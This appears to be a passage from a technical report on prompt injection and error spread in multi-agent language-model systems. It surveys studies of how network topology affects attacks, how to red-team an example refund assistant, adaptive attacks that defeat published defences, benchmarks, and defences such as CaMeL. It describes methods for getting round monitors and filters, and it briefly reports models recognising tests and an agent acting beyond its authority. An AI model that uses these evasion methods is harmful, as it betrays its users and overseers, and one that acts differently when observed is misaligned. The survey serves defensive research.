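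The meaning of a spectral radius of 1 varies between papers. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) treats it as the boundary at which unsupported claims start to grow. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which studies how agents pick up each other's preferences when judging answers, sets every agent's influence on itself to 1. This means the spectral radius can never be below 1, and a value slightly above 1 does not indicate an outbreak.

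### Enough links to be accurate

Fewer links between agents slow the spread of an error, but they also give agents fewer chances to compare answers. Niu and colleagues combine the two effects. In their model, each agent takes the majority answer from among its own and those of its neighbours. Each answer is independently correct with the same probability. They then ask how many neighbours an agent needs to reach a chosen accuracy.

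Their example has N = 32 agents, answers that are right 65 percent of the time and a target of 90 percent. Each agent then needs at least k* = 16 neighbours. The spectral radius of a graph with links in both directions is never smaller than the lowest number of neighbours any agent has, so every graph accurate enough has R_err ≥ 16 × q × τ. With τ = 0.12, three values of q lead to different conclusions:

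| Value of q | Consequence for a group that meets the accuracy target |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | Errors die out in every graph, however dense |
| 1/3 | Errors die out only if ρ is below 25 |
| 2/3 | No graph is both accurate enough and below the threshold |

The requirement of 16 neighbours assumes that the agents' answers are independent. Agents running on the same model tend to share mistakes, so a majority of 17 may be little more reliable than one agent. Extra links would then spread errors without the expected gain in accuracy. The calculation applies even less to the example assistant, whose agents do different jobs and don't vote.

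Niu and colleagues found in simulations that the threshold is gradual in groups of 32 agents. They ran 21,000 simulations and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents became infectious. With q at 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours and R_err was 0.64, and in 19.6 percent when each had 30 neighbours and R_err was 1.20. Most introductions failed even above the threshold, and a few caused outbreaks below it.

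### When an extra link changes nothing

All this assumes that an agent sends as much along a new link as along its old ones. Suppose instead that each agent passes the claim on a fixed total of b times, divided among its recipients. Niu and colleagues prove that R_err is then q × b for every graph in which each agent has at least one recipient. Adding recipients doesn't change R_err because each link becomes proportionally weaker.

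The right assumption depends on how the system delivers messages. An agent writes a note to M once, however many agents read it, so each additional reader adds exposure. Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns were closer to having a fixed budget of conversations, because agents talked in pairs and would not have had more conversations if they had known more agents. A comparison of two graphs is hard to interpret without the number of messages the agents sent in each.

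The budget result applies to the threshold for an outbreak, not its size. With q at 2/3, simulations under a fixed budget still produced outbreaks in 16 to 28 percent of runs, depending on the number of links.

Niu and colleagues then tested a real model, grok-4.3, in groups of six agents. The agents formed a ring, a graph in which each had four links, or a complete graph. The researchers gave one agent a false answer to each of 36 invented tasks and counted how many of its neighbours adopted the answer. For 12 of the tasks, they followed the answer until it stopped spreading.

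| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the false answer (mean, 36 tasks) | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The experiment's design largely fixed these results in advance, so they support the theory less than they appear to. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source, between 0.74 and 0.90, and a score of 0.80 for the false report. In all 420 decisions the model followed the rule of trusting the higher score. Two of the six sources scored below 0.80, so a third of the exposed agents adopted the false answer in every graph. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, which is how Niu and colleagues themselves describe it, but it provides little evidence of how readily grok-4.3 would believe a false report that carried no reliability score.

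### Where the attacker sits

The same number of hostile agents can do much more damage in some places than in others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to pick the same word from two options. Once a population had settled on one word, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other. They looked for the critical share, the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in half of the runs.

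The simulations of 10,000 agents used tables of how likely each model (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) was to choose each word given its last five encounters, because querying a model for every move would have cost too much. In the more unequal of two networks, about half the agents had four or five links, while a few hubs had up to 100.

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical share, unequal network | Median critical share, nearly equal network |
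|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with few links | 35% | 15% |

Attacks needed the fewest hostile agents at hubs in every condition, partly because hubs take part in more encounters. The ranking of places to attack was the same for all four models, but these are older models playing a very simple game, and the attack works by repetition without injecting any instruction. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many emails it would take to subvert the example assistant. They suggest, however, that placing hostile agents at random in a test can make a network with hubs look several times harder to attack than it is.

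An agent's position in the network also affected how much private data leaked. Liu and colleagues arranged six Llama agents as a hub and five spokes, and varied which agent held the private details. The attacker recovered 31 percent of the details when the hub held them and 26 percent when the attacker was the hub, but only 13 percent when the attacker and the agent holding the details were both spokes. In the example assistant, D is a spoke, but O, the hub, receives whatever D returns, so the records are at the hub for the rest of the request.

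The number of adversarial agents can matter more than their position in the network. In *Colosseum* (2026), several adversarial agents repeatedly broadcast the same false claim, such as that a colleague was away all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of adversaries in most of the graphs tested, including complete graphs, chains and stars. The attack affected the group's overall scheduling result less than it affected the agents' beliefs, so counting misled agents can overstate the damage to the task.

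### Experiments that compare whole graphs

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of connecting the agents. With six Llama agents, the attacker recovered 25 percent of the private details in a complete graph and 13 percent in a chain. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 19 and 11 percent. GPT-4o leaked only 2 to 5 percent in the same test, so the ranking of the arrangements was much less clear. Most leaks happened in the first two or three of ten rounds, so stopping after five would probably have prevented few of them.

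NetSafe, a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, had similar results. According to Liu and colleagues, it found that densely linked groups of agents were easier to subvert, that agents further from the attacker were safer, and that star-shaped groups deteriorated sharply once hostile content spread.

Khan and colleagues designed an attack that exploits extra links between agents. In their set-up, each link can carry only a limited amount of text, and some links have filters. The attacker splits a hostile prompt into pieces and uses a standard network-flow algorithm to find the routes that deliver them with the least total risk. The attack worked about 78 percent of the time in a complete graph and about 60 percent in a chain. The attacker needs partial knowledge of the graph and the filters, as well as knowledge of the target's model. A stranger emailing the example assistant would not normally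 have this information.

Liang and colleagues found a different order. They tested three frameworks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and the final agent carried out the planted command in 40 to 78 percent of attempts. Averaged over the frameworks, models and kinds of command, the rates were 64 percent for a star, 61 for a tree, 57 for a ring, 54 for a chain and 51 for a mesh. The mesh also had the lowest rate, 2.6 percent, after the researchers added a graph-based defence.

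The attack worked much better when it used the graph, most of which Liang and colleagues reconstructed by questioning the system through its public interface. Without this information, the attack pushed the hostile text towards every agent, and its success rate in one tree fell from 58 to 18 percent for harmless commands and from 46 to 6 percent for harmful ones. Two earlier attacks designed for single agents had succeeded against single agents in 37 to 77 percent of attempts, but never made the multi-agent systems take a harmful action. Splitting the work among agents can thus stop an attacker who ignores the structure while offering much less protection against one who has mapped it.

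The attack also worked in 17 of 20 scenarios on two existing applications that the researchers ran on their own computers, one for research and one for financial trading. The three failures show how the graph can stop an attack from spreading. In two, the hostile text was saved to a file that no agent read again, so the path had no next edge. In the third, the application converted its input into a table of numbers, which left little room for hostile text.

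### When another link helps

These studies seem to disagree about dense graphs. Liu and Khan found complete graphs the most exposed, but the mesh was the least exposed in Liang's tests. The attack by He and colleagues on messages in transit also shifted a group's answer far more often in a chain than when all the agents could write to each other. Passaro and colleagues found that fully connected populations were often harder to overturn. With Phi-4, the critical share for replacing the model's preferred word was 29 percent in a fully connected population and 13 percent in a network with four links per agent. With Llama, the order was reversed, at 24 and 31 percent. The expected order held in only five of eight combinations of model and word.

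Much of the disagreement about whether more links between agents help an attack comes from differences in what the attacker had to achieve. A leak succeeds once the detail arrives, and later messages can't undo it, so every additional route helps the attacker. To change a group's answer or convention, the attacker must persuade several agents. Additional links let each of them receive messages from agents that still hold the original view, which can make a wrong collective answer less likely.

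Liang's mesh doesn't fit this explanation, because its attacker also needed only one command to arrive. But the mesh was not a complete graph, in which the target would have been one hop from the entry agent. The shortest route took three hops and the route used in the attack took six, and at each hop an agent could reword or drop the command. Results for a "mesh" or a "star" are hard to compare unless the studies also give the distance from the entry agent to the target.

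Correction also requires an agent with information that the attacker did not supply. Shen and colleagues (2025), whose work Niu and colleagues summarise, found that groups with moderately sparse connections could suppress errors while preserving useful information. In the example assistant, M would give W the same false pallet rate that C had already used, so the extra link would increase agreement without adding evidence. A link from W to the carrier's site would let W detect the error, but it would also expose W directly to text from the web. The company would have to weigh a more reliable refund against a new entry point for attacks.

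## Testing the threat model by attack

Estimating spread requires attack success rates, and rates measured on one system seldom apply to another. The company that runs the example assistant can measure its own rates by attacking a copy of the assistant in which D's database holds invented customers and outgoing requests go to a recorder instead of the internet.

### Setting up the test

The tester starts by turning each objective into a condition that a program can check in the log. For confidentiality, the tester puts one code in Halden's contract and another in Morrow's. A run on Halden's refund fails if either code appears in a web address that R requests or in anything C sends, or if Morrow's code appears in the draft. The program must also check for compressed or encoded forms of the codes. For integrity of the answer, the run fails if the draft gives any refund other than 212 euros.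 For integrity of control, the tester lists the calls that the request needs, and the run fails if the log contains any other call.

The company should settle the conditions before the first run, because a small change in them can change the result. A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) required attackers to make an agent carry out a harmful action and to keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The company should leave out the second requirement, because a leak counts even if the employee notices it.

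The entry points are the edges in the graph whose labels include an outsider. For the example assistant, these are mail, attachments, web pages, C's downloads and the descriptions of installed tools. Each needs its own attacks, because a good result at one is little evidence about the others. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface.

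The number of attempts to allow the attacker is harder to set. The threat model allowed the stranger 200 emails in a month, but the test should allow more attempts. The stranger knows the graph and the agents' roles, so he could build a rough copy of the assistant from commercial models, try thousands of emails on it and send only the best. Published attack programs often make hundreds of attempts on a single task. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes a search-based kind, in which one model rewrites the hostile text and another judges how close the last version came to succeeding.

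Each hostile run also needs a harmless counterpart with the same request and similar mail. Agents sometimes make forbidden calls by accident, so *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of attacks whose goals are close to the user's own task, excludes violations that also occur without an injection. The harmless runs also show how often the system does its job. This matters because a system that refuses everything would look perfect if judged only by its attack success rate. *AgentSys* (2026), a design for defended agents, reports the share of tasks completed with and without an attack, as well as the attack success rate.

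### Counting hop by hop

Suppose the tester makes 200 runs with an email designed to get Halden's records sent to an outside "checking service". The log might contain the results below, which are invented for illustration. Each row counts only the runs that got past the row above.

| Step | Runs that got this far | Runs in which the step happened |
|---|---|---|
| R's report to O repeats the request | 200 | 60 |
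| O asks D for the records and gets them | 60 | 24 |
| O passes the records to C | 24 | 18 |
| C sends them out | 18 | 9 |

The attack succeeds end to end in 9 of 200 runs, or 4.5 percent. If the employee gets a correct draft in 184 of 200 harmless runs but only 150 of 200 hostile ones, the email also prevents a correct draft in many runs where nothing leaks.

Each rate needs a range of uncertainty. For a success rate p in n independent attempts, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

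(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the Wilson score formula gives a 95 percent interval. For 9 of 200 runs, the interval is 2.4 to 8.3 percent. For C's step, with 9 of 18 runs, it is 29 to 71 percent, which is too wide to tell whether C resists at all. The tester can narrow it without repeating the whole attack by saving the messages that O sent in those 18 runs and giving them to C a few hundred more times. The narrower interval applies only to those 18 messages, not to others that O might write.

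### Six agents and 14 attacks

Paul and Nandy ran a test of this kind on a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directed five agents, which retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance with regulations and wrote the output. The agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy defined 14 ways to attack the system and prepared 50 hostile texts for each. Two security researchers wrote the first versions by hand, and templates varied the names and formatting. Texts that failed in early rounds were revised to get past the standing instructions. An attack counted as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

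| Where the attack enters | Success of each attack | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions 22%, posing as the system 18%, redefining the task 16% | 19% |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents 48%, replies from outside services 44%, tool descriptions 42%, altered output formats 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned replies 36%, imitated system formatting 34%, flooding the context 28%, redirected delegation 26% | 31% |
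| The orchestrator's coordination | Misrouted tasks 32%, corrupted combination of results 28%, preventing the system from stopping 24% | 28% |

They then ran the attacks against four defences. The first signed each message and recorded who had contributed to it. The second checked each message's format and length, and any instructions it contained. The third limited each agent's tools to those its role required, and the fourth monitored communication for unusual patterns.

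| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on every message | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

In the table, each defence helped most with one kind of attack and had almost no effect on at least one other kind. A company that had tested only messages between agents would therefore have added signatures and remained as open to poisoned documents as before. Limiting tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but an agent can still do a lot of harm with the tools it is supposed to have.

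### How much the figures can bear

The sizes of the effects are less reliable than the pattern. The 48 percent success rate for poisoned documents comes from 50 attempts, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 61 percent. The interval is probably too narrow, because texts made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If the 50 texts were equivalent to ten independent ones, the interval would be 22 to 75 percent. The data therefore can't show that poisoned documents work better than altered output formats, which had a 38 percent success rate. The gap between tool outputs and user input is much too large to be chance if the attempts were independent.

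Reporting the highest rate among three models, all from 2024 and now outdated, also inflates Paul and Nandy's figures. If every model had a true rate of 40 percent, the highest of three independent results would average about 46 percent. The worst model may also differ between attacks, in which case the averages combine results from different models and don't describe any realistic system.

The overall figure for the four defences together doesn't follow from the table. The paper gives a reduction from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. Weighting the undefended row by the number of attacks in each group does give 31.2, but the same calculation for the bottom row gives

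(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2 percent.

The stated 4.2 equals the average of the first two groups alone. With 50 attempts on each of four attacks, the average must be a multiple of half a percentage point, so the 1.2 percent for messages must come from a different count, which the paper does not explain.

A bigger problem is that the comparison favours the defences. The researchers revised their texts against the standing instructions, then reused them unchanged against the four defences, so only the undefended system faced an attacker who had adapted to it. Signatures deserve particular caution because a deceived agent's signature is still valid.

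The study also has no figures for completed tasks, so how much the defences hinder normal work is mostly unknown. Paul and Nandy report a small delay of 225 milliseconds in a workflow of 15 messages, and a false alarm rate of 2.3 percent for the message checks. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29 percent of harmless 15-message workflows (1 − 0.977¹⁵) would contain at least one false alarm.

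### Attackers who revise their text

A defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks by learning what those attacks look like. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing a method to suit each one. Their programs proposed hostile texts, scored the results and revised the most promising texts. Most of the defences had been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but for most of them the new attacks raised the rate above 90 percent.

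Two of the three prompt-based defences are aimed mainly at prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, but revised attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, revising the attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. The separate detectors tested did little better, although PIGuard held the rate to 71 percent.

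The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the tool results probably caused it, not the user's request. The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacking model had no details of how MELON worked. Given those details, the model wrote texts that told the agent to ignore the hostile part when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

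Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, against detectors, access to the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending mail would not have. Their results therefore don't predict how often a real attack would work, but they show that a low success rate for fixed attack texts is no evidence of a low rate for a determined attacker. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded in 69 percent, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

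Automated attackers have improved since. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to attack defended systems while seeing only their outputs, and found leading defences still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defending agents, with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker found more successful attacks than human testers did and reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5.

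In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used eight teams of two attacking agents at once. The teams shared notes and their best attack texts, with at most 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. The goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the model was booking a tutoring session. A harmless goal tests whether the model keeps to the user's instructions, since a model that refuses to steal a password may only have recognised a crime.

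Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, withstood every attempt in 87 percent of scenarios when the limit was 150 attempts and in 66 percent when it was 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 34 percent and 10 percent, respectively. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in 1 percent of scenarios at the 320-attempt limit.

Those figures depend heavily on the attacker, which was a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon itself. When weaker models attacked, Argon withstood all or nearly all of the scenarios at 150 attempts. The swarm also did better when it could learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it failed to break 34 percent of scenarios with a fixed list of strategies, but only 5 percent when it began with an empty list and added each successful strategy. A tester who resets the attacker after every scenario will therefore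 report a system as safer than it is.

The Gemini models ran without the filters that normally surround them, and each attack needed to affect only the model's next step. The study therefore measures how well models separate instructions from data, and is much weaker evidence about a complete product. A smaller test used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo and kept Gemini 3.6 Flash's usual defences on. A version of the attack that used GLM-5.3 succeeded in six of them within 25 attempts.

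### Benchmarks for one agent and for several

AgentDojo, from 2024, is still the most common benchmark. It has 97 user tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office settings. Pairing them with attackers' tasks gives 629 test cases, and a program checks whether the attacker's action took place. Agent Security Bench, from the same year, covers ten scenarios and more kinds of attack, including poisoned memory. Both are now mainly of historical interest for measuring frontier models. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in the early benchmarks almost never worked by 2025.

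Both benchmarks test one agent at a time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies another gap, a lack of tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. The example assistant routinely does such tasks, since the complaint determines which price list R looks for. A defence that ignored everything in the mail would be useless to the company but would score well on a benchmark that lacked these tasks.

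*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for multi-agent systems. It contains five systems of four agents each, for education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks. Three of its six kinds of attack enter through text, and in the other three the attacker controls one or more agents. The researchers tested ten models, all now old, in AutoGen and CrewAI.

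Attacks that planted text in tool results succeeded 27 percent of the time with AutoGen's orchestrator, Magentic-One, and 56 percent when the agents took turns in a fixed order. The benchmark also distinguishes agents that refuse an attack from agents that try to carry it out and fail. Attacks by colluding agents succeeded in only 2 to 12 percent of attempts under Magentic-One, but the agents hardly ever refused. In nearly all the other cases they tried and failed, so a more capable model might carry out more of these attacks.

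Kavathekar and colleagues combine safety S and the share P of harmless tasks completed into one score. Its values match the harmonic mean, 2SP/(S + P), which is high only when both S and P are high. When the agents took turns, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the best safety score of the ten models, 54 percent, but it completed only 17 percent of the harmless tasks, so its combined score was 26.

The benchmark still leaves out much of what a threat model needs. Its attack texts are fixed, and for injections the attacker also adds a tool to the agents' list, which a stranger with an email account can't do. It reports whether an attack succeeded, but not at which hop it failed. Each case is a single task, so the benchmark can't test attacks that sit in a store and affect a later request. The company can use the benchmark's attack categories and four outcomes, but it has to run the tests on its own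 graph.

Gray Swan, a security firm, avoids fixed attack texts by running a public competition in indirect prompt injection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers as partners. In the results published in March 2026, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios involve tool use, coding and computer use by a single agent.

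### What current models withstand alone

Developers now publish figures that can serve as a baseline for a single agent. For example, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison on an indirect-injection benchmark from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
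| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 percent for Opus 5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose the benchmark and published the comparison, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and calls it its most robust model to that date. Sol still did hardly better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, so training against one attacker may give little protection against another.

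Citing the same system card, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 129 independent cases is compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent.

The success rate of a single attack attempt is not enough to predict the rate over many. Attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The measured rate over 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, because some scenarios resisted every attempt while others failed quickly. With Anthropic's additional safeguards on, it was 57.1 percent. The company therefore has to test 200 emails directly and record which safeguards were running.

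Newer models seem to be at least as robust to injection as their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but followed some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models did. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

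These low rates are hard to reconcile with those of Kurakin and colleagues, who did not test any Claude or GPT model. The attacker probably explains part of the difference, since 15 attempts are far fewer than 320 by a swarm that shares what it learns. The goals differ too. Gray Swan's scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as deleting data, which a model may refuse because it looks dangerous. Asking O to have a price table checked looks like office work, so the harmless goals are the closer match for the example assistant.

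The system-card figures apply most directly to R, which reads the mail. They provide little information about O, which receives a report from another agent, or about C, which receives an order from O. Replacing R's model with a more robust one should lower the first number in the hop count, but the tester would have to repeat the whole run to see how the other numbers changed.

Tests may also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An invented customer with an unusually neat contract could prompt that suspicion. The company can reduce the risk by building the test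 from old requests with the names changed and scattering the hostile emails among ordinary ones.

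## Choosing where to block the paths

The hop counts from a test show where an attack gets through. A defence has to act on one of those hops, either by removing an edge or node from the graph, so that nothing passes, or by weakening it, so that the attacker's text gets through less often. The difference matters most when the attacker can keep trying. In the invented test of the example assistant, 4.5 percent of hostile emails succeeded. A detector that stopped nine in ten of these would lower the rate to 0.45 percent, but a stranger who sent 200 emails would still have a 59 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

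A company can rank its defences by how little they rely on a model's judgement. The best option is to remove the connection that carries text to an agent. If the work needs that connection, the company can limit what the receiving agent may do, separate planning a task from reading outside text, and track where each value came from. Ordinary programs can enforce all of these measures. Filters and detectors come last because they judge text that the attacker wrote, often using a model that the same text could mislead.

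### Edges and permissions that no task needs

Some edges can be deleted with almost no loss. W needs no web tool and D needs no mail tool, so the harness shouldn't offer them. In the variant with the notes store M, stopping R from writing to M removes four of the eight paths from R to C. The other four pass through O, so a check at O again covers everything R can send to C. R can still report what it finds, but O has to save it to M.

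For the edges that remain, the company can limit what each agent may do. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates access to a system from authority to take a particular action. In one example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. The guide recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task, with separate approval for anything beyond it.

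In the example assistant, the employee could pick the customer from a menu. The harness would then give D a credential that opens only that customer's records and expires when the request ends. If an email got O to ask for Morrow's contract during the Halden request, the database would reject the query, however persuasive the email was. The harness has to base the credential on the employee's choice, not on O's message, or D becomes a confused deputy again. Employees could no longer ask questions that span customers, such as which customers overpaid last month, unless they asked for wider access. The measure also doesn't protect Halden's own contract from the stranger who wants it, because D needs access to that contract for the request.

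### A rule for one agent that several can break

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example, a mail assistant receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, giving it no access to private data, or requiring a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

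The rule applies to each agent separately. If the company counts only each agent's own tools, all five agents in the example assistant obey it. R and C can each take in outside text and send data out, D holds private records that include some text customers typed, and O and W have no such tools. But together the agents have all three properties, which are enough to allow the theft of Halden's records.

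The company would notice the problem if it also counted what the agents send each other. It would then find that C has all three properties as soon as O gives it a price table from the web and a table of shipments, which happens even in the harmless request. A safer reading of the rule treats any agents that exchange free text as a single agent. Meta also lets an agent switch properties during a session, for example by using the internet first and then permanently giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems. A harness could make the same switch for a whole group of agents.

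Human approval is a weaker check than it seems. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. Even a careful reviewer can miss data that an agent has hidden in an email as invisible characters. Meta also mentions users who confirm a warning blindly, and adds that its rule doesn't cover lesser harms such as false information in an answer. The inflated refund for Morrow would not break Meta's rule.

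### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so they describe six design patterns for more limited agents.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
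| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may give only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
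| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text, has no tools and returns results that the planner cannot see | Change those results |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

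A fixed plan may not be enough protection on its own. Suppose an assistant that tidies files commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Malicious text in a file could still cause the assistant to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. With map-reduce, a separate model would read each file and output only whether the file concerns tax. Malicious text could then do little more than cause its own file to be put in the wrong folder.

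Every restriction also removes something useful. For example, a database agent normally checks the result of a query and tries another if the first doesn't answer the question, but it can't do this if its model never sees the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare designs for ten applications by reasoning about them, without attack tests, so they give no figures for such losses.

In the example assistant, R could report to O on a form with fixed fields for the type of complaint, the carrier's name, chosen from a list, and the invoice number. O would never read a sentence from the mail, and W, which has no tools, could read the full complaint and answer it. The employee would have to handle any complaint that didn't fit the form.

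### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the code-then-execute pattern into a working system for one agent:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program that calls the tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. If a step requires someone to read outside text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools.
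3. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the record.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the company's policies and blocks calls that break them.

Hostile text can change a value but can't add a step to the program. If the text replaces the recipient of an email, a policy can still stop private data from going to the new address. The records serve the same purpose as Costa and colleagues' labels.

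Reports vary widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, but Garby and colleagues saw a large drop on banking tasks when the policies were on. Sequeira and colleagues, who propose a rival defence, cite a test on the AgentDyn benchmark in which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks, which are the hardest kind for a program written in advance.

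CaMeL was designed for single agents, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that installing it in every agent does not secure a multi-agent system. They asked an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants, with a database agent to fetch the data and a notification agent to send the message. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outsider.

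The programs of the orchestrator and the database agent did not change, because the line reached neither planner. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into a sentence instructing the notification agent to send it. The notification agent's planner treated the whole sentence as its user's instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

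They also prove that this weakness exists in any system of two or more agents arranged as a tree, if at least one tool returns untrusted text and agents may use results in later requests. An agent with a subordinate can quote the untrusted text in a request to that subordinate. An agent without one returns the text to its superior, which can quote it in its next request. The example assistant does this whenever O quotes part of R's report in a request to C.

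Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving planner sees only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's result. For example, O could tell C to calculate a refund from two variables, the price table and the shipments, and C would write its script without seeing the contents of either.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 combinations of task and attack per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 percent is about nine successes, all through boundary laundering. The attackers' goals came from a single-agent benchmark, so an attacker who targeted the boundary between agents might well do better.

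| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
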